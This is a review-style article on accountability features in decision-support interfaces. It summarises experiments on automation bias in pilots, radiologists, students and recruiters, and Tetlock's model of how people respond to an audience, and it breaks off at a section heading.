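# Accountability features in user interfaces: how people respond to them and whether they check automated outputs

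## What accountability features are and the errors they are meant to prevent

Accountability features are the parts of a user interface that show people that someone can identify them, observe them, evaluate them or ask them for reasons. Designers add them to screens where software gives advice and a person makes the final decision, hoping that the person will check the advice before acting on it.

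In an invented but ordinary example, a benefits officer opens a claim for housing support. The software has already recommended refusal because it calculated that the claimant's income is over the limit. The officer's name appears at the top of the screen, with a notice in small type that the system logs every decision. Below the notice are a box for a written reason, a button marked "Approve" and a link to the claimant's payslips. The software has counted a one-off back payment as monthly income. Anyone who opens the March payslip can see the mistake, but the officer has forty more claims to get through that day.

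The name, the log notice, the reason box and the button all affect whether the officer expects to answer for the refusal. The payslip link instead lets the officer check the software's work, and it would be just as useful to an officer who is never audited.

### Answering to someone

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain and justify one's actions to someone (the audience) who can judge them and attach consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, who studies public administration and had ministers and European agencies in mind. Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, his word for the audience, in which the actor must explain and justify conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

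Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Nobody has to impose a sanction, but if none is possible, the actor is only handing over information. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency, although people often treat the words as synonyms, because a record can be open to everyone without any particular body looking at it. By that standard, the log notice on the benefits screen may provide little accountability. If no one reads the log, the officer isn't answering to anyone, and an officer who has worked there for a year probably knows that no one reads it.

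Officers account for a decision after making it, but a designer wants to influence the decision itself. Accountability can do this because, as Bovens observes, many actors foresee a bad verdict and adjust their conduct to avoid it. The effect therefore depends on what the officer believes about the audience when pressing the button.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, ask who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. A designer can ask the same about a screen. The benefits screen names who must answer but leaves the rest unspecified. The audience might be a supervisor, an appeals tribunal or the claimant. It might judge how the officer reached the decision (process accountability) or how the decision turned out (outcome accountability).

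Responsibility, unlike accountability, means having a task or an outcome as one's own to look after, whether or not anyone will ask for an explanation. An officer who opens the payslips because a wrong refusal could leave a family homeless is acting out of responsibility, and would do so even with the log switched off. People often confuse the two. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, attributes some of the confusion to a habit, strongest in American writing, of using "accountable" to praise a person's character, with a meaning close to "a sense of responsibility". He contrasts this with accountability as a mechanism through which someone can call a person to account. Names and logs are part of that mechanism, and whether they also make an officer care more about the claimant is a question for experiments.

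### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias means using automated advice instead of looking at the evidence. The advice may be a recommendation, a classification, a draft or a proposed action, as long as a person can accept or reject it. The psychologist Linda Skitka studied the problem for four years with researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, her final report to the agency, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error occurs when a person follows wrong automated advice even though better evidence was available.

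The officer who approves the refusal even though the payslip is one click away makes a commission error. If the software had not flagged a fraudulent claim and the officer had approved it for that reason, the error would have been one of omission. Omission errors are harder to design against because nothing on the screen looks suspicious.

Overreliance is a broader term for accepting automated advice when it is wrong, whether or not the person could have known. If the payslip link were removed from the screen, the officer's approval would still be overreliance, but it would no longer be a commission error. The opposite mistake is under-reliance, rejecting automated advice when it is right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about both. A feature that frightened officers into overruling the software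 on every claim would eliminate overreliance, but they would also reject its correct advice.

It is unclear how much of this is specific to machines. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. By contrast, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found a difference when they asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among people who believed the guidance came from AI, those with warmer attitudes towards AI did worse at the task, whereas trust in humans made no difference among those who believed it came from humans. Both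 results could hold, because wrong advice can reduce accuracy whatever its source, and enthusiasm for AI may make some people more open to it.

### Why accountability might help

Most studies of accountability features draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes heuristic processing, where a person relies on a quick cue or rule of thumb, from systematic processing, where the person works through the evidence. Sánchez applies this to medicine, describing how doctors move between fast pattern recognition (System 1) and slow analysis (System 2), and how experts use both.

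"The computer is usually right" is often a good heuristic. If the software is right on nineteen claims in twenty, an officer who approves everything saves a lot of time and seldom errs, but the heuristic doesn't help the officer spot the claim that the software got wrong.

Accountability is supposed to shift people from heuristic to systematic processing. Someone who expects to be questioned prepares by thinking of objections the audience might raise, and the obvious place to look for an objection to the refusal is the payslip. This shift happens only under some conditions. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it, or makes it worse.

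People who slow down to check also need enough knowledge to recognise an error. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that interventions aimed only at removing bias have had inconsistent results. An officer who does not know the rule on back payments can study the payslip carefully and still approve the refusal. Skitka also suggests that people may notice the contrary evidence but discount it in favour of the automation, in which case a reminder to check would be of little use.

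### What people gain and lose with an imperfect aid

Skitka's first experiment in the NASA report is useful because it measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Throughout each flight, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft. They also watched a map, pressing a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint, and four gauges, pressing a button when one went into the red. If they didn't react, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. The eight flights contained 100 of these events.

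Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. According to the instructions, the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid gave no alert for six events and a wrong directive for six others, so it was 94% reliable for alerts, 94% for directives and 88% overall.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without an alert, while students without an aid missed 0.18. (Skitka reports the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65% in the discussion, but 2.44 misses out of six gives about 59%.) When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it on an average of 3.92 of six occasions, even though the correct reading was on their screen. One student followed none of the six wrong directives, and 23.1% followed all of them.

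The students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

| Mean correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong (by subtraction) | 11.83 | 5.64 |
| All 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

With the aid, the students gave about eleven more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed. A manager who looked only at the total would buy the aid unchanged, while an inspector who looked only at the twelve failures would remove it, and performance would fall. The total also gives every event equal weight. On these figures, the aid does more harm than good if a mistake on one of the twelve is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on a routine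 event. That ratio is rough, partly because Skitka counted any button press on the six unannounced events, right or wrong, as a sign that the student had noticed. Still, in some kinds of work, mistakes on unusual events are the more serious ones.

A designer therefore wants to keep the eleven and recover some of the six. A fair test of an accountability feature has to cover both rows of the table, because a feature that makes people slow or distrustful can lose more on the 88 routine events than it gains on the twelve.

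The students thought the aid was less accurate than it was, estimating about 81% for alerts and 82% for directives, so blind faith in it does not explain their errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This is about the most direct rationale for accountability features that the experiment offers. If people make more errors when the machine seems to be in charge, a feature that returns responsibility to them might reduce those errors. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from 39 students who filled in a questionnaire after the flights, and those who had followed the aid all session might well have concluded afterwards that it had been in charge.

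### Experts make the same errors

Professionals might do better than students working for course credit, who have little at stake and little training. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on a task from their own job. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Before choosing, they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had picked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

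The accuracy figures below come from Dratsch and colleagues, and the group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America.

| Experience | Readers | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
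| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested category was too high, the least experienced readers leaned towards it significantly more than either of the other two groups. But even readers with more than 15 years of practice on average got over half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong. When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed nearly the same, so a supervisor who saw only those cases could not have told who was checking.

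The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the percentages compare mammograms that carried a right suggestion with mammograms that carried a wrong one. They do not show how the same radiologists would have read the difficult images alone. Sánchez adds that twelve errors in 40 is far more than clinical systems produce and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but poor evidence of how often it misleads them at work. Five people is also a small sample for a claim about very experienced radiologists.

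In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Of the scans with these false markings, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Expertise may protect people fully on some tasks, but each figure is based on 30 ratings, so the study may have been too small to detect the effect.

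Neither experiment provides much evidence about omission errors, where the AI fails to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of these errors with ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the effect was in the same direction as for the students with the gauges.

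The benefits in Skitka's table also appear in medicine. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people, according to Sánchez. Removing the AI would mean finding fewer cancers, so hospitals have good reason to keep it and look for ways to get readers to check it. Dratsch proposed in the RSNA release that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help. His experiment did not vary accountability, so evidence for that remedy has to come from studies that did.

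## Choosing whom users answer to, for what and when

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on accountability, with mixed results. People who are held accountable sometimes weigh the evidence more carefully, but they may also agree with whoever will judge them or defend what they have already done. Philip Tetlock, who ran many of these experiments, told Beck (2017) in an interview that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability made people more self-critical and more resistant to bias.

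Before writing the log notice on the benefits screen, a designer has to decide who will review the officer's decisions, what the reviewer will judge, and when the officer will learn about the review.

### Tetlock's model

Tetlock's social contingency model assumes that people avoid mental effort when an easier way of coping will do. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) describe how people's responses to an audience depend on what they know about it and whether they have already taken a position.

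When people know what their audience thinks and have not yet committed to a position, the easiest response is to adopt the audience's view. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic. For example, an officer who knows that the team leader dislikes seeing the software overruled can approve the refusal without opening the payslip.

People who don't know what their audience thinks can't copy its view, so they must imagine the objections a critic might raise and either answer them or change their position. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism. Designers usually want this because the officer looks for mistakes in the refusal before issuing it.

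People who have committed themselves can look weak or incompetent if they change their minds, so they put most of their effort into finding reasons why they were right, a response called defensive bolstering. An officer who refuses the claim and then hears that an auditor wants to discuss it will probably reread the file for evidence that supports the refusal. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

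### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues tested the model on 325 people, who gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. The researchers promised one group that its answers would be confidential and untraceable. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's views, some expected a liberal and some expected a conservative.

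Within each group, some participants wrote down their thoughts on the issues before rating the policies, and the others rated the policies first. Coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant the person saw only one side of the issue, and 3 meant they recognised competing considerations without connecting them. The attitude ratings also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

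| Audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, ratings given first | Attitude, thoughts written first | Attitude, ratings given first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

As the model predicted, people showed the most complex thinking when they wrote their thoughts first and did not know their partner's views. Among people who gave their ratings first, those who expected a conversation thought in simpler terms than those who did not. Committing to ratings first did not by itself have this effect, since people with no audience scored about the same in either order.

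The experiment varied whether people had a chance to organise their thoughts before committing themselves. It did not compare early warning with late warning, because all the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they gave any opinion. Even the defensive participants had this warning, which suggests that early notice is not enough if the screen asks users to decide before they have organised their thoughts.

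People moved towards their partner's politics only when they had written down their thoughts first. This result went against the model, in which Tetlock had described agreement with a known audience as a shortcut that should work with or without time to think. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that these participants had tried to understand their partner's perspective and had partly adopted it. Giving people more time to think may therefore lead them to agree more with an audience whose views they know.

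The experiment is better evidence about how people think than about whether they catch mistakes, because the political questions had no correct answers. Even the highest average score, 2.05, was well below the score for recognising competing considerations. Accountable participants felt more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) but liked the experiment more (4.16 against 3.37).

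### When accountability reduces bias and when it does not

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce effortful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reasoned than in a particular result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

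These conditions make it harder to get through a review without thinking. An officer can satisfy an ill-informed reviewer with a weak explanation, and an officer who sees the review as snooping may put more effort into getting around it than into reading payslips.

Accountability does little to prevent mistakes that extra effort cannot fix, such as those of an officer who never learned the rule on back payments. It can make bias worse when the biased answer is also the easiest to defend, or when people feel they should use every fact in front of them. Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which accountable people stuck with losing investments, avoided risky or ambiguous options, and gave more weight to barely relevant facts. Easily defended answers are a particular worry with automated advice, because many managers will accept "the system recommended it" as an explanation.

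Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of analysts judging whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. The evidence is sometimes ambiguous, so even good analysts will make errors. Equally skilled analysts may demand different amounts of evidence before warning of a weapons program, depending on which error they think their superiors will punish. Similarly, a benefits officer who answers only for overpayments may refuse more claims, including valid ones, without getting better at telling valid claims from invalid ones.

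### How well the findings carry over to work

In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (*Journal of Behavioral Public Administration*, 2019), Aleksovska and colleagues systematically reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour. This supports the general claim that accountability can improve judgement, although they warn that the findings do not always transfer to public administration.

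*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) uses that review to show where the evidence is limited. About 83% of the research was done in laboratories and 73% used student samples, and the effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals. The most frequent finding was that accountable people took longer to decide, which is a sign of effort but does not guarantee a better decision. Aleksovska and colleagues' search log covers published articles, books and conference papers, so the review may have missed unpublished experiments that found no effect.

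The 2022 paper also reports three new experiments, with 86 students, 77 regulatory professionals, and 85 judges and other legal professionals. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt semi-public organisation, half suggesting that its chief executive had mismanaged it and half suggesting otherwise. They then estimated the likelihood of mismanagement and justified their answer from memory.

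In the first two experiments, some participants received a written notice that someone would assess their judgements. The notice had no effect, and the debriefings suggested that participants sometimes missed or disregarded it. In the third experiment, with judges and legal professionals, the accountable participants instead expected to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors. They recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes, but they were no more likely to connect the arguments for and against mismanagement in their reasoning. Because this experiment changed both the participants and the form of accountability, it cannot show exactly how much the face-to-face meeting mattered. Still, the results give designers reason to doubt that a short written notice will make users feel accountable.

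It is also harder to keep an audience neutral at work than in a laboratory. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. The staff first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to justify their predictions.

When they were accountable, account and research staff gave the data more weight, while creative staff gave it less. Brown attributes the difference to their usual supervisors, who favoured analysis in account and research departments and empathy and personal judgement in creative departments. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate.

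More encouragingly, accountable people in the same experiment relied more on their own judgement when the data were a poor guide to consumers' reactions, so they had paid attention to the quality of the data. But a designer cannot assume that users don't know what "a reviewer" wants. An officer who has watched managers praise fast, uniform decisions will have a good idea, even if nothing on the screen indicates it.

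### Answering for the process or the outcome

Many laboratory researchers have favoured process accountability, in which people answer for their reasoning rather than for outcomes. They think it gives people a motive to reason well, and they worry that people who answer for outcomes become anxious or defensive about results they cannot fully control. But the advantage depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found across three studies that process accountability improved judgement in simple tasks, where each piece of information counted for a fixed amount, but gave no such advantage in tasks where the meaning of one piece depended on another.

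A much longer experiment favoured accountability for outcomes. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 volunteers through a ten-month forecasting tournament. They estimated the probabilities of events such as a North Korean missile test or a case of Ebola in the European Union, and could revise their estimates until the answer was known. The researchers gave all the volunteers the same training in forecasting methods, then randomly assigned them to a standard of accountability.

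The outcome group answered only for accuracy. The process group received monthly scores out of 100. Half of each score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half from trained raters' judgments of how useful the written justifications were. The hybrid group answered equally for accuracy and process.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The outcome group's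 lead over the process group grew during the tournament. Among individual forecasters, that lead was smaller, about 0.018 points, and the hybrid and outcome groups did not differ detectably.

A comparison group with no accountability scored 0.411, but that gap is less trustworthy. Its members joined by a different route, were not randomly assigned, and had no training. Training may not explain the gap, since a separate outcome group that also had no training scored 0.269. But the comparison group also received no feedback on its forecasts, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of accountability from the benefit of feedback.

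Process accountability was better for sharing knowledge. Raters changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of the justifications from the process group, 9.9% of those from the hybrid group and 8.2% of those from the outcome group. About 85% of these changes made the rater more accurate, whichever group the justification came from. The hybrid standard kept most of the outcome standard's accuracy and most of the process standard's persuasiveness. This is a good reason to combine the two where colleagues need to learn from one another's reasoning, though Chang and colleagues tested only one process score and only an equal weighting of process and outcome.

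The forecasters also received unusually good feedback. They learned the results of about three questions a month, and those held accountable for accuracy received a score for each. Benefits officers may never learn whether a decision was right, because a claimant they wrongly refuse may not appeal and a mistaken payment may go unnoticed. If officers were judged on outcomes, their assessments would depend mostly on luck unless someone regularly rechecked a sample of claims. That reviewer could apply a hybrid standard, checking whether each decision was right and asking how the officer reached it.

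People can also learn to satisfy either standard without doing better work. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Similarly, an officer whose score depends on successful appeals might avoid refusing anyone who seems likely to appeal. Process standards can turn into rituals that mainly impress superiors. An officer whose score depends on opening documents, for example, might open them all without reading them.

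### Turning the conditions into interface text

The wordings below apply Lerner and Tetlock's conditions to the benefits screen. They are invented, and none of the experiments above tested them.

| Condition | Text or timing that fits | Text or timing that works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officers learn of the review before forming an opinion | Notice appears before the recommendation | Notice appears after the officer presses "Approve" |
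| They don't know the reviewer's preferred answer | "We review approvals and refusals alike." | "Your manager expects you to follow the recommendation." |
| The reviewer cares about accuracy | "The reviewer will compare your decision with the claimant's documents." | "The reviewer will check how many claims you closed." |
| The reviewer judges the process | "Be ready to explain which evidence you used." | "Every decision that we overturn will lower your score." |
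| The reviewer is well informed | "The reviewer is an experienced benefits officer." | "An administrator will check that you completed the form." |
| The review has a legitimate purpose | "We review claims because a wrong refusal can cost someone their home." | "We monitor your activity." |

An organisation that wants a hybrid standard could combine the texts about documents and evidence, so that officers expect to answer for both the decision and the reasoning. The text also has to be true, and even then officers will learn what kinds of answers the reviewer favours. After a few months, their experience of the review may matter more than the wording.

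### Two messages about the same claim

Suppose two officers open the housing claim with the miscounted back payment. Both know the rule on back payments, and neither has formed an opinion. One officer's screen reads, "Your manager will see whether you followed the system." The other's reads, "A reviewer will ask how you reached this decision."

The officer who answers to the manager knows that the manager counts departures from the recommendation, and can easily guess which answer is safe. Approving the refusal requires no explanation, whereas opening the payslip might reveal a reason to depart from the recommendation. Tetlock's model therefore predicts that this officer will tend to approve the refusal without checking. The message would cause a commission error, but the manager's figures would show only that the officer had complied.

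The officer who answers to the reviewer has no approved answer to copy. The reviewer is likely to ask how the officer knew that the claimant's income was over the limit. If the officer says "the system calculated it", the reviewer may then ask whether the officer looked at the payslips. The model predicts that this officer will tend to open the March payslip, notice the back payment and reject the recommendation. Decisions will also take longer, including on the many claims where the software is right.

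This contrast is a prediction from the theory, not an experimental result, and it depends on what the officers believe about their audiences. If officers know that the manager admires people who catch the software's mistakes, the first message could encourage them to overrule the software too often. If reviewers always side with the software, the second message could produce the same compliance as the first. The 1989 experiment also casts some doubt on the prediction for the first officer, because participants who gave their opinions without writing down their thoughts did not shift towards the views of a known audience. However, they were rating familiar political issues, and an officer facing a new claim may have no opinion to set against the recommendation.

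## Telling users they will answer for relying on an automated aid

Most of the experiments behind Tetlock's model did not involve a machine. A smaller group of experiments is closer to the benefits officer's situation. Participants worked with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong, and the researchers told some of them they would have to answer for their work.

### Simulated flights with students and pilots

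Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this idea with simulated flights in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). According to Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues in *Check the box!* (2023), participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Before they started, these participants learned what they would answer for, and they checked the aid's recommendations more.

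The standards users were held to probably mattered. Both cover the moments when the aid fails, so users could not meet them just by obeying the aid quickly.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, also reported a benefit. Fifty-two undergraduates did a visual search task that simulated identifying friends and enemies in combat, with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than students with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Shah and Bliss infer that accountability can offset the harm done by an unreliable aid. That is the natural interpretation, but the difference would also disappear if accountability had made students with the 80% aid do worse. The sample was small for comparing four combinations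 of accountability and reliability, and an aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives people far more reason for suspicion than most software does.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that both experiments were limited by the presence of the researcher, who acted as an authority figure. A notice on a screen usually has to work without one.

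In an experiment published in 1998 by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The pilots, who flew highly automated "glass cockpit" aircraft with computer displays, completed simulated flights that included opportunities for omission and commission errors.

The researchers did find a difference when they then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had described the same pattern in two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to verify it and made significantly fewer errors.

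The finding does not establish that accountability works as long as people really feel it, because nobody assigned the pilots to feel accountable and the result is only a correlation. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, and might check them just as often without the feeling. Checking could also influence how accountable pilots say they feel, since a pilot who has just caught an automation error has good reason to report feeling accountable. The 1998 analysis was also post hoc. The researchers had not planned it as the test of their hypothesis, and such analyses are more likely to turn up a pattern by chance. The planned comparison could have shown that accountability causes checking, but it found no significant effect.

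That result does not prove that accountability is useless to pilots. They already answer to airlines and regulators, so an experimenter's instruction may have made them feel little more accountable. This would fit Aleksovska and colleagues' finding that accountability affects students more than professionals.

### Ordering people to verify, and telling them why

A designer could instead tell people to check the aid, without making them answer to an audience. Skitka tested this in the second experiment of the NASA report, which used the same simulator, with its gauges, waypoints and unreliable aid. Of the 144 students she recruited, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Each person or pair completed four flights, during which the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

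The students received one of three kinds of training. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they must do so. She told a third group that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, explained omission and commission errors, and instructed them to verify every directive. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with each directive.

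| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| Explanation of the errors, plus "must verify" | 2.59 |

Only the training affected commission errors. Neither the word "Verify" on the screen nor a second crew member made a significant difference. Skitka reports that the group that learned about the errors did better than both of the others. Its advantage over the "can verify" group seems reliable, but its advantage over the "must verify" group is less certain because the gap was only 0.72 errors, while scores within each group varied by about two errors and each group had only about 32 crews. Even the best group followed 43% of the wrong directives.

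None of the measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The on-screen prompt's failure is easy to explain, since "Verify" appeared only when the aid issued a directive. The training's failure is more discouraging, because participants had been told that people miss events when the aid is silent.

Pairs made about as many errors as people flying alone, which suggests that adding a colleague may not improve checking. Skitka had reasons to think a second person might or might not help. Two people have more chances to notice a problem, and people often try harder in company, but they also tend to put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. The pilot and co-pilot were both responsible for monitoring, though the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The second person may have had no influence, or the benefits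 and drawbacks may have cancelled out.

Skitka does not report how the trained crews did on events where the aid was right, so the training may have reduced how much they benefited from the aid.

### A warning and a reminder for recruiters

Kupfer and colleagues made the most direct comparison between telling people that they are responsible and telling them that the software makes mistakes. They used a personnel selection task. The question matters in hiring because Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated processing. A recruiter who approves whatever the software recommends may undermine that protection.

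The 93 participants were mostly psychology students with an average age of 23. They imagined they were human resources professionals and used a dashboard to fill two positions, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each position, they had up to ten minutes to choose and rank five of ten applicants.

The opening screen of the dashboard listed the applicants with an assessment of their suitability and a few keywords. Participants could click through to a profile of each applicant, then to detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, and then to the transcript of a chatbot interview about the applicant's personality. The researchers planted three mistakes for each position. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it failed to recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants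 could find these mistakes only in the profiles and the detailed pages.

All participants read a description of the dashboard, and the control group received no other instruction. A second group also received a warning that an algorithm had compared the applications with the job requirements, that "errors might occur" with such systems, and that it was "essential to verify the dashboard's assessment by checking all relevant information".

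A third group instead read a reminder of responsibility, which summarised Article 22 and then stated that "you are obligated to verify the dashboard's assessment" and "You are responsible for the selection decision." It also said that participants would later answer questions about their reasoning, although nobody asked them any. The reminder therefore combined responsibility with accountability for the process, and participants read about both before the task.

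| Average per participant | Control | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first position | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detailed pages visited, second position | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, first position | 27.47 | 35.95 | 24.47 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second position | 15.22 | 32.22 | 17.77 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first position | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
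| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second position | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of their own decisions, from 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking. For the first position, warned participants visited nearly twice as many detailed pages as the control group. For the second, they spent about twice as long on the chatbot transcripts, and clicked more and visited more pages there. The other differences in checking were not statistically significant, including the one in detailed pages for the second position. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on any measure.

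The extra checking did not lead to better choices. One reason may be that the task left little room to improve, since every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five. Another may be that some of the checking was in the wrong place. For the second position, the significant increases were all in the chatbot transcripts, which did not reveal the planted mistakes, so click counts alone would have made this group's checking look more useful than it was.

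Across all participants, those who spent more time on the profiles and detailed pages, and visited more of them, tended to choose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. Like the finding on pilots' feelings of accountability, this evidence is correlational. Careful people may both check more and judge applicants better.

Warned participants also rated their own decisions significantly higher than the control group rated theirs, although they had not chosen better. This is partly because two of the four questionnaire items asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking. People who had opened more pages could truthfully rate themselves higher on those items. Still, if an organisation asked its recruiters whether the warning had helped, they would probably say that it had.

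The evidence against the reminder is weaker than the headline result suggests. Participants who received it visited about two more detailed pages than the control group for the first position, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.90 fewer to 8.20 more, which includes an effect as large as the warning's (6.86 pages). Kupfer and colleagues compared each message with the control group on their measures of checking, but did not report a direct comparison between the two messages. They also removed four participants who had finished both tasks unusually fast. This is a common way to exclude people who don't take an experiment seriously, but it can also exclude people who accept the dashboard's ranking without checking it.

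Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much the opening screen summarised each applicant. Half the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant's overall match, and half saw ratings out of five for education, abilities and personality. The researchers expected the single percentage to discourage checking. Participants who saw it did spend less time on the opening screen (106 seconds against 181 for the first position, and 63 against 106 for the second), but they checked the other pages about as much and chose about as well. They may have left the opening screen sooner because it told them too little, or because it had less to read. Kupfer and colleagues recommend avoiding highly summarised scores, but apart from the time spent on the opening screen, their results give little support for this.

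In another experiment, several of the same researchers used a clickable applicant dashboard (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024, *The application of AI in digital HRM*). People paid more attention to applicants whom the AI had ranked higher. Those who looked at all the applicants with similar frequency also searched more intensively and made better selections. Messages about responsibility or about the AI's shortcomings did not change the relationship between how evenly people searched and how well they selected.

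This null result concerns a narrower question than Kupfer's. A message could make everyone search more evenly without changing that relationship. But the result doesn't support the reminder of responsibility, and it is a reason not to expect too much from the warning.

### What money adds

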